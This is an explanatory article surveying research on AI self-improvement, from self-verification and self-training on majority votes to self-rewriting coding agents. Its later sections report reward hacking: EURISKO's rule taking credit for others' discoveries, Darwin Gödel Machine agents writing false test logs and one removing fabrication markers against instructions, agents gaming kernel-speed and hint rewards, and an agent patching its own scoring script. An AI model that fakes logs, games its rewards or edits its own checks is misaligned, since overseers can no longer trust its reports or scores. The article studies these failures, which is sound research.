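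Suppose a model writes 100 answers and 60 are right. Its check accepts 90 per cent of the right answers, which is 54, and 40 per cent of the wrong ones, which is 16. That leaves 54 right answers among 70, or 77 per cent, and a gap of 17 points. If the check had accepted 70 per cent of both kinds, it would have kept 42 right and 28 wrong, which is still 60 per cent. In general, if a share a of the answers is right, and the check accepts a share t of the right ones and w of the wrong ones, the share right after the check is

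at / (at + (1 − a)w)

The answers a model approves are more likely to be right than its answers overall only if it approves right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. A check that approves nearly every right answer is therefore useless if it approves wrong answers at the same rate.

The same check helps much less on a hard problem. If only 10 of the 100 answers are right, it accepts 9 right answers and 36 wrong ones, so four out of five accepted answers are wrong. Hard problems therefore need a much stricter check, and models are most overconfident on them.

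Song and colleagues measured the gap by drawing 128 answers per question from base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further on demonstrations or preferences. The smallest models had no gap on mathematics, even though some of their answers were right. For larger models, the researchers expressed the gap as a share of the possible improvement and found that, at least with some ways of checking, it grew with the amount of computation used to train the model. In the example above, that share would be 17 of 40 points, or 43 per cent. When one model wrote the answers and another checked them, the gap grew with the ability of the checker and shrank with the ability of the writer. A better writer makes fewer mistakes, and those that remain are harder to spot.

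Most of the models gained nothing on questions of fact. This makes sense because a model that never learned a date has nothing to check its answer against, while on a reasoning problem it can at least go through the steps again. These were base models from 2024, much weaker than current systems, so the pattern is more likely to hold today than the sizes of the gaps.

A model can also select among its answers without judging any of them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) measures the gap by majority vote, which takes the final answer the model gives most often, and finds a gain on three sets of test problems. If 40 of 100 attempts give the right answer and the other 60 are scattered over many different answers, the vote picks the right one, but it picks the wrong one if 50 of the attempts share the same mistake.

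### Self-preference and shared errors

A judge shows self-preference when it rates its own output above equally good output from elsewhere. Chen and colleagues cite early research in which model judges agreed with people about 80 per cent of the time but were biased by an answer's position and length, and favoured their own answers.

Kaddour and colleagues looked for this bias in their software experiment. GPT's estimates were 23 points higher for its own fixes than for fixes by another company's model. Gemini, however, rated GPT's fixes 19 points above its own. GPT's fixes did pass more often, so both judges had some reason to prefer them, and the 23 points can't all be bias. Every combination of author and judge was overconfident, so self-preference could not have been the main cause of the overconfidence.

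Errors that the author and judge share are harder to remove. Suppose an agent has to write a program that sends a monthly bill, and it takes "monthly" to mean every 30 days. A judge built on the same weights will probably read the request the same way and approve the program. Hiding the author's identity would not help, because the approval comes from a shared misunderstanding of the task rather than bias towards the author.

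Using a model from another company to check answers helps only if it makes different mistakes. Kaddour and colleagues asked all three models to predict, before any work began, whether each task would succeed. The models agreed on 87 per cent of the tasks, but only 13 per cent of those agreements were correct. When the researchers asked them to look for flaws instead, the models agreed on 44 per cent of the tasks and were right in 38 per cent of those cases. When models all tend to be optimistic, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

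### Do stronger evaluators bring more improvement?

Chen and colleagues rank formal verifiers highest among evaluators, followed by tests and other ways of running a program, then learned judges, and last a model's unaided opinion of its own work. Learned judges rank below tests because their own competence limits them and a system can learn to exploit their weaknesses. Unaided signals, such as a model's stated confidence or the agreement among its own answers, are the easiest to obtain and apply to the widest range of tasks, including those a proof checker can't evaluate, such as writing a poem.

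The claim that self-improvement is stronger where the evaluator is stronger is presented as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. The best example given for weak evaluators is an experiment called Mirror Loop, in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside information. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 per cent over the rounds, as the models increasingly reworded what they already had. A single verification step in the third round restored progress. However, the 55 per cent figure measures how much the text changed, not whether it improved.

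A more basic weakness of the comparison across fields is that proof checkers and tests exist mainly for mathematics and code, where models may improve more easily for other reasons, such as the large supply of clear problems. A fair test would keep the task the same and change only the evaluator. Song and colleagues come closest. They paired the same writer with different checkers and found larger gains with more capable ones. But all their checkers were models, so the result supports the claim only for comparisons between learned judges.

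The claim is plausible as a rule of thumb, but a weak evaluator does not rule out improvement. Chen and colleagues cite a method that makes a model better at programming by training it further on its own code, without any verifier. Majority voting also produces gains, even though it relies on a signal at the bottom of the ranking.

A strong evaluator also doesn't guarantee that a result is what people wanted. Khaitan and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to verify every solution to their conjectures. Two of the proofs that passed were useless because the written questions had left out a condition. One question didn't rule out a = 0, for which the equation imposed no real restriction. The proofs were correct but didn't answer the intended questions, so the researchers excluded both.

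Lean confirms only that a formal statement follows from its assumptions. Someone must still check that the statement means the same as the question in ordinary language, and that the assumptions are acceptable. For several of the harder conjectures, the proofs assume geometric facts that Lean's library cannot yet express. Khaitan and colleagues had one model translate each formal statement back into English and a second model, the judge, compare the translation with the source. This caught mistakes in earlier drafts, including a missing condition. The judge approved all thirteen proofs that the researchers had formalised, including the two useless ones, presumably because those two formal statements matched the faulty questions. Even with Lean, the strongest kind of evaluator, the researchers therefore relied on a learned judge, which itself depended on people who knew what the questions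 were for.

### What models know about their own workings

A model that could observe its own workings might detect a mistake that leaves no trace in its answer. This would be introspection in a strict sense, because the model would have information about itself that an outsider reading the same record would not. Kaddour and colleagues cite Lindsey (2026) for evidence that language models have some limited awareness of their internal states, and that it affects what they do. Such awareness could be a basis for self-assessment. But in Kaddour and colleagues' own work, where the same models wrote and reviewed a long piece of software, it was of little practical use to the reviewers.

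A language model has no internal clock, so asking it how long it took is a simpler test. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents how long they had spent on a task they had just finished. Without the time cues in the record, the typical error grew fivefold for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.5-fold for GPT-6 Astra and 1.9-fold for Claude Fable 5.1. Most of the increase came from short questions that the agents had stretched to fill a requested time. The agents had apparently worked out the time from the record, as anyone else could have. Before starting, they mostly overestimated how long they would need, and the same kinds of model also overestimate how often they will succeed.

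An outside observer with much less information can sometimes judge a model's success better than the model itself. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tests a small agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, on household tasks in a simulated world. Among repeated attempts at the same task, the agent's stated confidence separated success from failure with an AUROC of 0.65. Counting the steps it had taken gave 0.75.

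## Training a model on its own verdicts

When a model selects the best of its own answers, it benefits from the generation–verification gap on that question only and has to repeat the work for the next one. Training on the selected answers makes the gain last. The model answers a question several times, each answer gets a score, and the training program adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The updated model then repeats the process. In preference training, the scores come indirectly from human raters. If they come from the model instead, training also builds its mistakes of judgement into its weights.

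People still contribute before the training starts. Yang and colleagues count a method as self-improvement if it runs without continuing human labels, even when it relies on outside verifiers or reward models. One method that meets this definition may need a complete answer key, while another may need only a single line of code.

### Keeping reasoning that reaches a known answer

STaR, a method from 2022, starts with a few worked examples and a large set of problems with answers but no worked solutions. Suppose a model writes ten solutions to a problem whose answer is 42, and four of them reach 42. The program then trains the model on only those four. The answer key determines which solutions are used, and the model saves people the work of writing a solution to every problem.

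Checking answers against a key does not separate sound reasoning from lucky guesses. Chen and colleagues describe a later method, ReST-MCTS*, that scores the intermediate steps for this reason. Another, Re-ReST, uses feedback from the task to repair failed attempts, so it would try to fix the six solutions instead of discarding them.

### Scoring one's own answers

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) did not use the answer key. According to the summary in *Dr. Zero* (2026), the model judges its own outputs, and the training program turns those verdicts into preference data. A model might write four explanations of a tax rule and give them 3, 4, 2 and 5 points. The program then pairs the explanations that got 5 and 2 points, as if a human rater had preferred the first to the second. The same weights produce both the answers and the verdicts, so a round of training can improve both. In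 *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the model also rates its own verdicts and trains on the better ones.

People still write the scoring instructions and the starting examples, but they no longer have known answers to guard against wrong verdicts. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), which used a separate reward model, acknowledges that without checkable answers, the quality of that model's judgement limits how good the trained model can become. Where answers are easier to check, a model's own verdicts can be enough for some progress. Chen and colleagues cite a method in which a model started from unlabelled questions, filtered its own solutions, and improved its results in mathematics, science and programming.

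### Rewarding agreement and confidence

Training can also use the majority vote among a model's own answers as the label. Suppose a model attempts a problem ten times. Six attempts give the same wrong answer, three give the right answer, and one gives a different wrong answer. The most common wrong answer becomes the label, so those six attempts earn a reward of 1 and the other four, including the three correct ones, earn 0.

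Training now makes the mistake more common. If each round doubles the mistake's weight relative to the other answers, its share rises from 60 to 75 per cent (1.2/1.6) after one round, and the right answer's share falls from 30 to 19 per cent. After two more rounds, the shares are 92 and 6 per cent. The average reward rises each round because more of the model's answers match one another.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give the general rule. If the majority answer has probability p, an update pulls that probability towards

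pk / (pk + 1 − p)

where k is greater than 1, and larger the more freely the training lets the model move away from its starting point. With p = 0.6 and k = 2 this gives the 75 per cent above, although a real update covers only part of the distance. Whether the answer is right does not enter the formula. As long as the same answer keeps winning the vote, p approaches 1.

Related methods skip the vote and reward the model's confidence, measured from the probabilities it assigns to its own words. He et al. show that these rewards also make the model more likely to give the answers it already favored.

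They then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model with 1.7 billion weights, for a long time on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, majority voting did as well as training on the true answers, or better. Later the accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They also tried four confidence rewards and adjusted the settings of each method separately, but nearly every run followed the same pattern. The most stable run lasted about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the problems, before its accuracy fell.

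The early gains come from problems that the model usually, but not always, gets right. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, its preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it had preferred at the start. Training on wrong labels was not always harmful. In one run, the majority answer was wrong on almost all of the 32 training problems, but the model still improved on two separate sets of competition problems. The added confidence evidently carries over to other problems, and it helps on those where the model's initial preference is right.

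Training stayed stable for 600 updates with 128 problems or fewer, but with 512 or more, the model always ended up increasing its reward while becoming less accurate.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) attributes this to the weights that all the problems share. Some changes to those weights, such as a bias towards small numbers, push every answer in the same direction. With N problems, each gets about 1/N of the training signal, while the signal from all of them reinforces the shared bias. The more problems there are, the longer the model takes to settle on an answer to each, and the more time a slight shared bias has to grow and overturn the individual answers. In the worst case, the model gives the same answer to every problem, and every vote is unanimous.

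Ding works this out for problems with two possible answers and three votes each. The average push on an answer with probability p is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

which is 0.048 for a 60 per cent answer, again whether or not it is right. The push is strongest, at 0.096, when p is about 0.79. In simulations, collapse set in when λ²N ln(0.096/F) passed about 2.6, where λ measures how strongly the shared bias affects each problem. If λ is 0.1, a model that starts at 60 per cent on every problem collapses with more than about 370 problems, and one that starts at 70 per cent can take about 1,900. Above 79 per cent the theory predicts no collapse from a small bias, however many problems there are.

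In a small real network, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back, which is good evidence for the mechanism. However, the theory's predictions for individual runs were right no more often than predicting collapse every time.

People who use these methods still supply the questions, whose final answers must be easy to compare. They also need some correct answers to know when to stop training, because the reward keeps rising even during a collapse.

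### Inventing the tasks

A model can also write its own questions. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model invent programming puzzles and solve them. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three hidden, and the model must supply the hidden part. If the program doubles a number and adds 1, and the output is 9, the model should answer 4. Python runs the programs and checks the answers, so no vote is needed.

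The model gets no reward for inventing a puzzle that it always or never solves. For any other puzzle, the reward is 1 minus the model's success rate, so solving a puzzle in two of eight attempts gives a reward of 0.75, and solving it in six gives 0.25. The reward is therefore highest for puzzles that are difficult but still solvable.

A programming model with 7 billion weights improved its average score on outside coding and maths tests from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. Its maths average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, though it was trained only on code. A model with 3 billion weights gained 5.7 points overall, and one with 14 billion gained 13.2. On tests resembling the invented puzzles, the smallest model levelled off, while the larger two were still improving after 200 updates.

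"Zero" refers to the puzzles. The starting model had already learned from human text and code. Zhao and colleagues chose the kinds of puzzle, wrote the prompts, banned Python packages that could do damage, and required each program to give the same output when run twice. They also supplied one example program, which returns its input unchanged.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the code runner as well. They made two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers them. The Challenger earns most when half of the Solver's answers agree. The Solver then answers each of 8,000 new questions ten times, a filter keeps those on which three to seven answers agree, and the most common answer becomes the label. The results for a 4-billion-weight model show both the gain and its limit:

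| Round | Average maths score | Model's own labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.58 | – |
| 1 | 48.06 | 79% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 69% |
| 3 | 49.07 | 63% |
| 4 | 46.52 | not reported |

About 5.5 of the 6.5 points came in the first round. A Solver trained on questions from an untrained Challenger reached 45.01, so part of the gain did not depend on the Challenger learning to write better questions. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, peaked after one round. The percentages in the last column are approximate because they are based on using GPT-4o's answers as the truth. People still chose a subject with clear final answers, and Huang and colleagues do not expect the method to transfer easily to creative writing or dialogue.

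In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) removed human text from an earlier stage, the training of the starting model. One part of their system searches for programs that generate useful training data, and another learns to predict those data. More computation predictably improved the learner's predictions of natural data it had never trained on. They call this an initial proof of concept, and a model needs more than better prediction to be a useful assistant.

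### Confirmed errors and hacked judges

R-Zero's filter drops questions that are too easy or too confused, but it keeps a question when six out of ten answers share the same mistake. Such mistakes seem to become more common as the questions get harder, which would explain the fall in correct labels from 79 to 63 per cent. Huang and colleagues describe this as a potential bottleneck. They do not establish that it caused the drop in round four, and the 32 problems with wrong majorities suggest that bad labels alone don't necessarily ruin a model quickly.

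Rewarding a model for confidence makes its most confident mistakes the hardest to remove. Chen and colleagues cite research finding that such rewards particularly favour high-confidence errors. A confident mistake receives nearly as much reward as a confident correct answer, while a hesitant mistake receives little, so training may replace it with another answer.

A model can also raise its score without being mistaken about the answer. One reward that He and colleagues tested was the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its words. At 90 per cent per word, a ten-word answer has a probability of 35 per cent and a hundred-word answer about 0.003 per cent, so the model learned to write very short answers. Rewards for low average uncertainty led the model to pad its answers with repeated text, which is easy to predict.

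*G-Zero* (2026) describes a similar failure on open-ended questions, which have no single right answer. A model called the Proposer writes questions with hints, and it gets a larger reward the more a hint changes the probability that a second model, the Generator, gives to an answer. The first two rounds worked well enough to report. In a trial third round with an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the Generator's answers had become so short that a quality filter rejected all 1,994 candidate training pairs. The researchers attributed this partly to reward hacking, in which the Proposer had found odd hints that changed the probabilities a lot but gave no useful guidance. The filter's minimum length, a crude rule that people had set in advance, was enough to expose the failure.

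### Loss of variety

A model can settle into a few habits even when a reliable checker grades its answers. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) examined the 3- and 7-billion-weight versions of Absolute Zero and found that their outputs became less varied during training. The trained models solved more problems than the original models when given a few attempts per problem, but the original models solved more when given many. The difference with many attempts was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that training made the models lose some solutions, but it fits the view that much of the training made existing abilities more reliable and added few new ones.

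The questions a model invents can become less varied while still looking different. R-Zero penalises questions whose wording overlaps with others in the same batch. Without the penalty, its maths average was 45.76 instead of 49.07. But *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that differently worded questions may exercise the same reasoning skill, and that comparing questions within one batch does not prevent a model from repeating them in later rounds. Chen and colleagues cite a related finding that long conversations between copies of a model drifted into the same patterns whatever topic they began with.

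The best-known form of this problem is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the rare parts of the original data. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024. It can happen without any bad judgement, as the example of a normal distribution (a bell curve) shows.

Draw n samples from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², where the variance measures the spread. Fit a new curve to the samples, using their average m as its mean and their average squared distance from m as its variance. Then draw n samples from the new curve and repeat. The samples always lie a little closer to their own average than to the true mean:

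Σ(xᵢ − m)² = Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − n(m − μ)²

On average, the first term on the right is nσ². The second is σ², because the average of n samples has a variance of σ²/n. That leaves (n − 1)σ², and dividing by n gives an expected new variance of

(1 − 1/n)σ²

With n = 100, each round loses 1 per cent of the variance on average, so after 100 rounds 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, is left. The median run keeps only about 13 per cent, because a few runs that keep much more raise the average. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n would remove the average loss, but the median run would still fall to about 36 per cent. The mean also wanders, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

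Rare material disappears from language much as it does from a bell curve. A phrase that occurs once in 1,000 sentences has about a 90 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 100. If the next model learns only from that sample, it may never produce the phrase, and later models will have nowhere to learn it.

### Real data and outside checks

The bell curve collapses because every sample comes from the previous curve. If ten of the 100 samples in each round came from the original distribution instead, the expected share of the original variance remaining after the next round would be at least 0.99 × (0.1 + 0.9v), where v is the current share. This lower bound settles at about 0.91, so ten real samples per round would preserve, on average, more than 90 per cent of the variance indefinitely.

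Real data helped R-Zero too. Training the 4-billion-weight model on human-labelled problems alone gave an average score of 48.99, while two rounds of R-Zero followed by the same labelled problems gave 51.34. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) proposes adding a little human guidance to self-play, to keep the invented tasks from drifting and becoming too similar. Chen and colleagues report a theoretical argument that a system degenerates if the share of its training signal that comes from outside falls to zero, but they find that nobody has established how much is needed in practice.

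Checks that do not depend on the model's opinion help keep false answers out of the training data. He and colleagues expect them to scale better than votes or confidence, since a compiler does not become less accurate as the model improves. They tested a puzzle in which the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. Checking the arithmetic is much easier than finding the combination, so they let the model check its own solutions. After about 200 updates, the model began to exploit its own checks and the rewards became less accurate, but their accuracy recovered and the share of puzzles the model really solved kept rising. The result depended on the model's ability to follow instructions. A model without instruction training succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt.

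Training can be unstable even when the reward is accurate. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which Lin rewarded a model only when its programs passed a genuine check. The model's first-attempt success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to nearly zero. Penalties for moving too far from the earlier model did not prevent the collapse.

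## Agents that rewrite their own program

An agent that can edit software can improve itself without training by rewriting its own harness. Chen and colleagues consider this the most concrete way for an agent to rewrite itself. Computer scientists designed such programs long before language models could write code. The best-known early design required a standard of evidence that current systems are not built to meet.

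### Proof before rewriting

In 2003 the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how statements in a formal system can refer to that system. The program has two parts that share the computer's time. One works on whatever problem its owner has set. The other, the proof searcher, goes through possible proofs, starting from axioms that describe the computer, the environment, the program's own code and a utility function, which scores how well things turn out.

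The searcher looks for a proof of one particular kind of statement about a rewrite:

expected utility of switching to the rewrite now > expected utility of continuing to search

When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine switches to the rewrite. The right-hand side includes any better rewrite the machine might find later, so a rewrite has to be better than both the present program and waiting. The searcher is part of the code, so the machine can also replace its method of finding proofs under the same rule.

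Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* that such proofs are generally impractical. When the agent sped up a training program by loading each batch of data in advance, one seven-hour run was enough to test the change. To prove beforehand that the change would help, a Gödel machine would need axioms about the timing of the disk and the processor and about the data that might arrive, and it would have to deduce the running time from them. If the rewrite changed the instructions to a language model, the axioms would have to cover billions of weights, and nobody knows how to deduce from a model's weights how well it will program. Even if the axioms covered all of this, Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements have no proof, so the machine could miss rewrites that would help.

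A person still has to supply the initial utility function. The machine can rewrite that function too, but only if it proves that the change raises expected utility under the current one, so every later rewrite depends on the initial version. If that version rewards only fast training, the machine could correctly prove that a rewrite raises expected utility even though it ruins the model.

### A rule that claimed credit for others' work

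The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat took a more practical approach with EURISKO, a program he was running by about 1981. It consisted of rules of thumb, such as looking at the extreme cases of any idea that has proved useful. Some rules applied to the subject being studied, and others to the rules themselves, producing new ones. Each rule had a number for its worth, which rose when the rule helped to discover something valuable. EURISKO spent more time on the rules with the highest worth.

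A rule that EURISKO invented soon reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat found that the rule searched for valuable discoveries made by other rules and added its own name to the list of discoverers. This early case of reward hacking was possible because EURISKO stored the credit for discoveries in memory that the rules could edit.

EURISKO also needed a lot of help. In 1981 Lenat won a national tournament of the science-fiction war game Traveller with a fleet that the program had helped him design. Between runs, he had gone through its results and discarded the unpromising ones. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40 per cent.

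### Testing in place of proof: the Darwin Gödel Machine

Most current self-rewriting agents replace the proof with a test. The best known is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI introduced in 2025 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) classifies it by what it updates (an agent's code) and what guides the updates (a benchmark).

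The system starts with one simple coding agent and builds up an archive of its descendants. Each round has four steps.

1. **Picking a parent.** The system draws an agent from the archive at random, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. **Editing.** A model reads the record of a task on which the parent failed and suggests a new feature. The parent then adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
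3. **Testing.** The resulting child attempts a small set of programming tasks, and more of them if it does well.
4. **Keeping.** The child enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The weight that an agent receives in the first step is

1/(1 + exp(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + c)

where s is its score as a fraction and c is the number of its children. An agent that solves half of the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. One that solves only 30 per cent and has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. The designers wanted this because a change that lowers the score at first may make a later improvement possible.

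Over 80 rounds, the score on tasks from SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and had begun to write several solutions and choose among them. The final score was lower when the designers removed the archive, so that each round could build only on the latest agent. It was also lower when the starting agent made all the edits.

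One run of the system on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. The system could change its prompts, tools and control code, but not the language model, the benchmark tasks, the scoring, or the rules for choosing which versions to modify and which new ones to keep.

Some agents still cheated by writing false logs that made it look as if they had run tests and passed them. The designers then scored agents on avoiding such fabrication, using special markers in the logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions. Unlike EURISKO, which could change its own record of credit, the agent could not change the scoring program, but it could still edit the logs that the program used.

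### AIDE² and hidden tests

Choosing rewrites by their test scores can produce agents that are good only at the test. Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI designed AIDE² to make this less likely. AIDE² improves a research agent, which receives code and a way of scoring it, then edits the code to raise the score.

AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, the research agent works on a set of tasks within a fixed dollar budget and sees a public score after each attempt. It submits one solution per task, and a program grades these solutions on private data. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their private grades, then proposes a rewrite. If the rewritten agent has a higher average grade than any before it, the outer agent edits that version next. Because the budget is fixed, a new version cannot get a higher grade simply by spending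 more.

During an unattended eight-day run, the outer agent made 99 proposals, and seven set a new best grade. The average grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own research agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two other complete runs produced only two and four accepted rewrites, so getting seven may have been luck.

The winning grade is partly luck, because each grade is noisy and AIDE² keeps the highest of about a hundred. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the final agent on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection.

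| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests, rating) | 1536 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests, percentile from 0 to 1) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code, % improvement) | 15.0 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent improved on the starting agent on all four benchmarks, but its lead over the human-built agent is convincing only on ALE-Bench. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the differences between the final agent and the human-built one are about as large as the measurement error or smaller. WeatherBench 2 was a single task with three runs per agent, and the human-built agent's results varied widely across its runs.

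The most useful rewrites seem to concern search and memory. The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution and put the whole history of its attempts into every prompt. The final agent divides its attempts among five strategies, such as conservative changes and aggressive rewriting. Every five steps, it takes its best solution and tries to improve it with a different strategy. It also reads a short summary instead of the full history, which makes its prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark. Shorter prompts leave more of a fixed budget for further attempts.

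A better harness can partly make up for a weaker model. On ALE-Bench with a larger budget, the cheap model Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the final harness, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 in the original one. On MLE-Bench, however, the new harness did not measurably improve Fable 5's performance.

AIDE² also reduced reward hacking, although the grade did not measure it. Srikanth and colleagues asked the agents to speed up kernels, small programs that each do one calculation on a graphics chip. The agents saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train models, and counted a case as reward hacking if more than half of the speed gain disappeared or the kernel crashed. The starting agent hacked the reward in 55 per cent of 38 cases, the human-built agent in 39 per cent and the final agent in 32 per cent. The human-built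 and final agents differed by only three cases, so the fall from the starting agent is more reliable.

The outer agent could rewrite the research agent's harness, including how it searched and which solution it submitted, but could not change the models, the tasks, the budgets or the rule for accepting a rewrite. The private scoring was less well protected. One task's scoring script crashed on all of its test cases whenever a single case failed, and the final agent's code includes a patch that prevents this. An agent whose code can repair its own scoring might also be able to damage it. This patch made the score more accurate, but part of the higher grade may come from the repaired script.

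### ELITE and selection without scores

An agent might instead decide which changes to keep by reading them. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) tried this with a system called ELITE, described in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*. One of the researchers is Schmidhuber, who had required a proof for every rewrite more than twenty years earlier.

In each of ten rounds, a model reads the agent's source code and proposes seven changes, each meant to fix a specific weakness. The agent makes each change in a separate copy of the same parent. A fixed script rejects copies that do not run or that contain edits to files the agent is not permitted to change. The agent then compares the remaining copies, reads one to three of them closely and writes a new version that combines the changes that fit together. A stricter script checks that the new version can call its tools and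 complete a basic run. If the new version fails, the parent stays in place.

For example, one copy reported each command's exit code, a number that shows whether the command failed, but it hung when the output was long. Another copy handled long output but left out the exit code. The combined version returned all 100,000 lines of a test's output and the correct exit code. The two copies' scores might have shown which was better, but not that their changes could work together.

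Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with their own reruns of two systems that select agents by score, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM). HGM judges an agent by how well its descendants do. All three systems started with the same harness and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash with fixed weights. The benchmark scores are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| | Start | DGM rerun | HGM rerun | ELITE |
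|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (60 tasks) | 60.0 | 86.7 | 88.3 | 85.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (50 tasks) | 64.0 | 63.3 | 65.3 | 73.3 |
| Polyglot (50 tasks) | 64.0 | 62.7 | 64.7 | 69.3 |
| Task runs used to guide the search | – | 810 | 800 | 0 |
| Hours | – | 43.2 | 15.7 | 4.9 |
| Cost | – | $45 | $30 | $8 |

On SWE-bench Pro, ELITE and the DGM differ by less than one task. The DGM and HGM had selected their agents on those 60 tasks, and their scores on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot ended about where they started. ELITE's gains carried over to both benchmarks, by about five tasks out of 50 on Verified and three on Polyglot. The comparison comes from ELITE's developers, and the three systems had different search budgets. The DGM's developers had reported that its gains carried over to other models and programming languages, so its failure to improve on the other benchmarks here may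 depend on the model or the settings.

The 85.6 per cent score is also higher than the share of sound tasks in SWE-bench Pro as a whole. Either the 60 chosen tasks include a smaller share of broken ones, or the agents passed some tasks they should not have.

Much of the rise from 60 per cent probably came from fixing basic flaws in the first agent, which could change an existing file only by rewriting all of it and could see at most the first 10,000 characters of a file. In the run that Ren and colleagues examined in detail, the first accepted version scored 81.7 per cent, and the four accepted after it added only five points, with two drops along the way. Six of the seven separate copies in that first successful round scored between 76.7 and 83.3 per cent, so almost any of the proposed repairs would have brought most of the gain. A more developed agent, mini-swe-agent running on Claude Opus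 5.5, had less to repair and rose from 71.7 to 83.3 per cent.

ELITE still relies on verifiers, but they check whether the agent works, not how well. When the researchers removed both scripts, the average SWE-bench Pro score fell to 59.4 per cent, slightly below the starting agent's score. In a single run, they also chose the best of the seven copies by its results on 30 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks. The resulting agent scored 91.7 per cent on SWE-bench Pro but 62 per cent on Polyglot, two points less than the starting agent, as one would expect if selecting by score tailored the agent to one benchmark.

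ELITE could change the agent's prompts, tools and control code. The model was fixed, and the instructions prohibited changes to the tests, the scoring and the program that ran the rounds.

### The cost of verification

An agent may take one working session to rewrite its program, but testing the new version takes a session for every task in the test. Testing ten versions on 60 tasks therefore takes 600 sessions. Srikanth and colleagues also found that evaluating a candidate cost far more than proposing it, so they used the more capable model for proposals and a cheaper one for everything they had to run many times.

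Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured how much of the expense goes on checking. They gave agents a series of tasks, as in everyday use, and let them improve between tasks. They then separated the tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) used for doing the tasks from those used for improving the agent. The second amount is what they call the RSI tax, after recursive self-improvement. It covers three main kinds of work:

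- **Verification:** running the current agent and its possible replacements on tasks it has already finished, to decide which version to keep.
- **Exploration:** studying past attempts, making extra ones and looking for changes to propose.
- **Writing:** producing the new code, skills or notes.

Not counting the tokens spent on the tasks themselves, verification used 74.8 per cent of the tokens in a system called Meta-Harness, 78.1 per cent in EvoSkill and 93.6 per cent in RRSI. Meta-Harness and RRSI change the agent's harness code, and EvoSkill writes reusable skills for the agent. With task tokens included, verification used about 61 per cent of RRSI's total. The study did not include the Darwin Gödel Machine, AIDE² or ELITE, so the figures show only that verification can use most of the tokens in such loops.

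Two features of the study probably make verification look more expensive than it would often be. The original EvoSkill tests new skills on a fixed set of tasks, but Zhang and colleagues gave it a changing set, so it had to retest its old versions each time. In one series this retesting took 497 million tokens, while the 89 tasks themselves took 182 million. The study also counts tokens rather than money. For Meta-Harness and EvoSkill, about 98 per cent of the tax was text that the models read, and providers usually charge less for reading than for writing, especially when a model rereads the same text.

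The more troubling result is that a baseline agent with a simple notebook matched or exceeded the accuracy of Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and used 66 to 71 per cent fewer tokens on average. After every four tasks, this agent looked at its failures and, without testing anything, revised a note of at most 2,048 tokens, which it read before each new task. On the terminal tasks with a DeepSeek model, it solved 70 of 89, Meta-Harness solved 69 and an agent that learned nothing solved 62. One task is no real difference in accuracy, but Meta-Harness used more than three times as many tokens.

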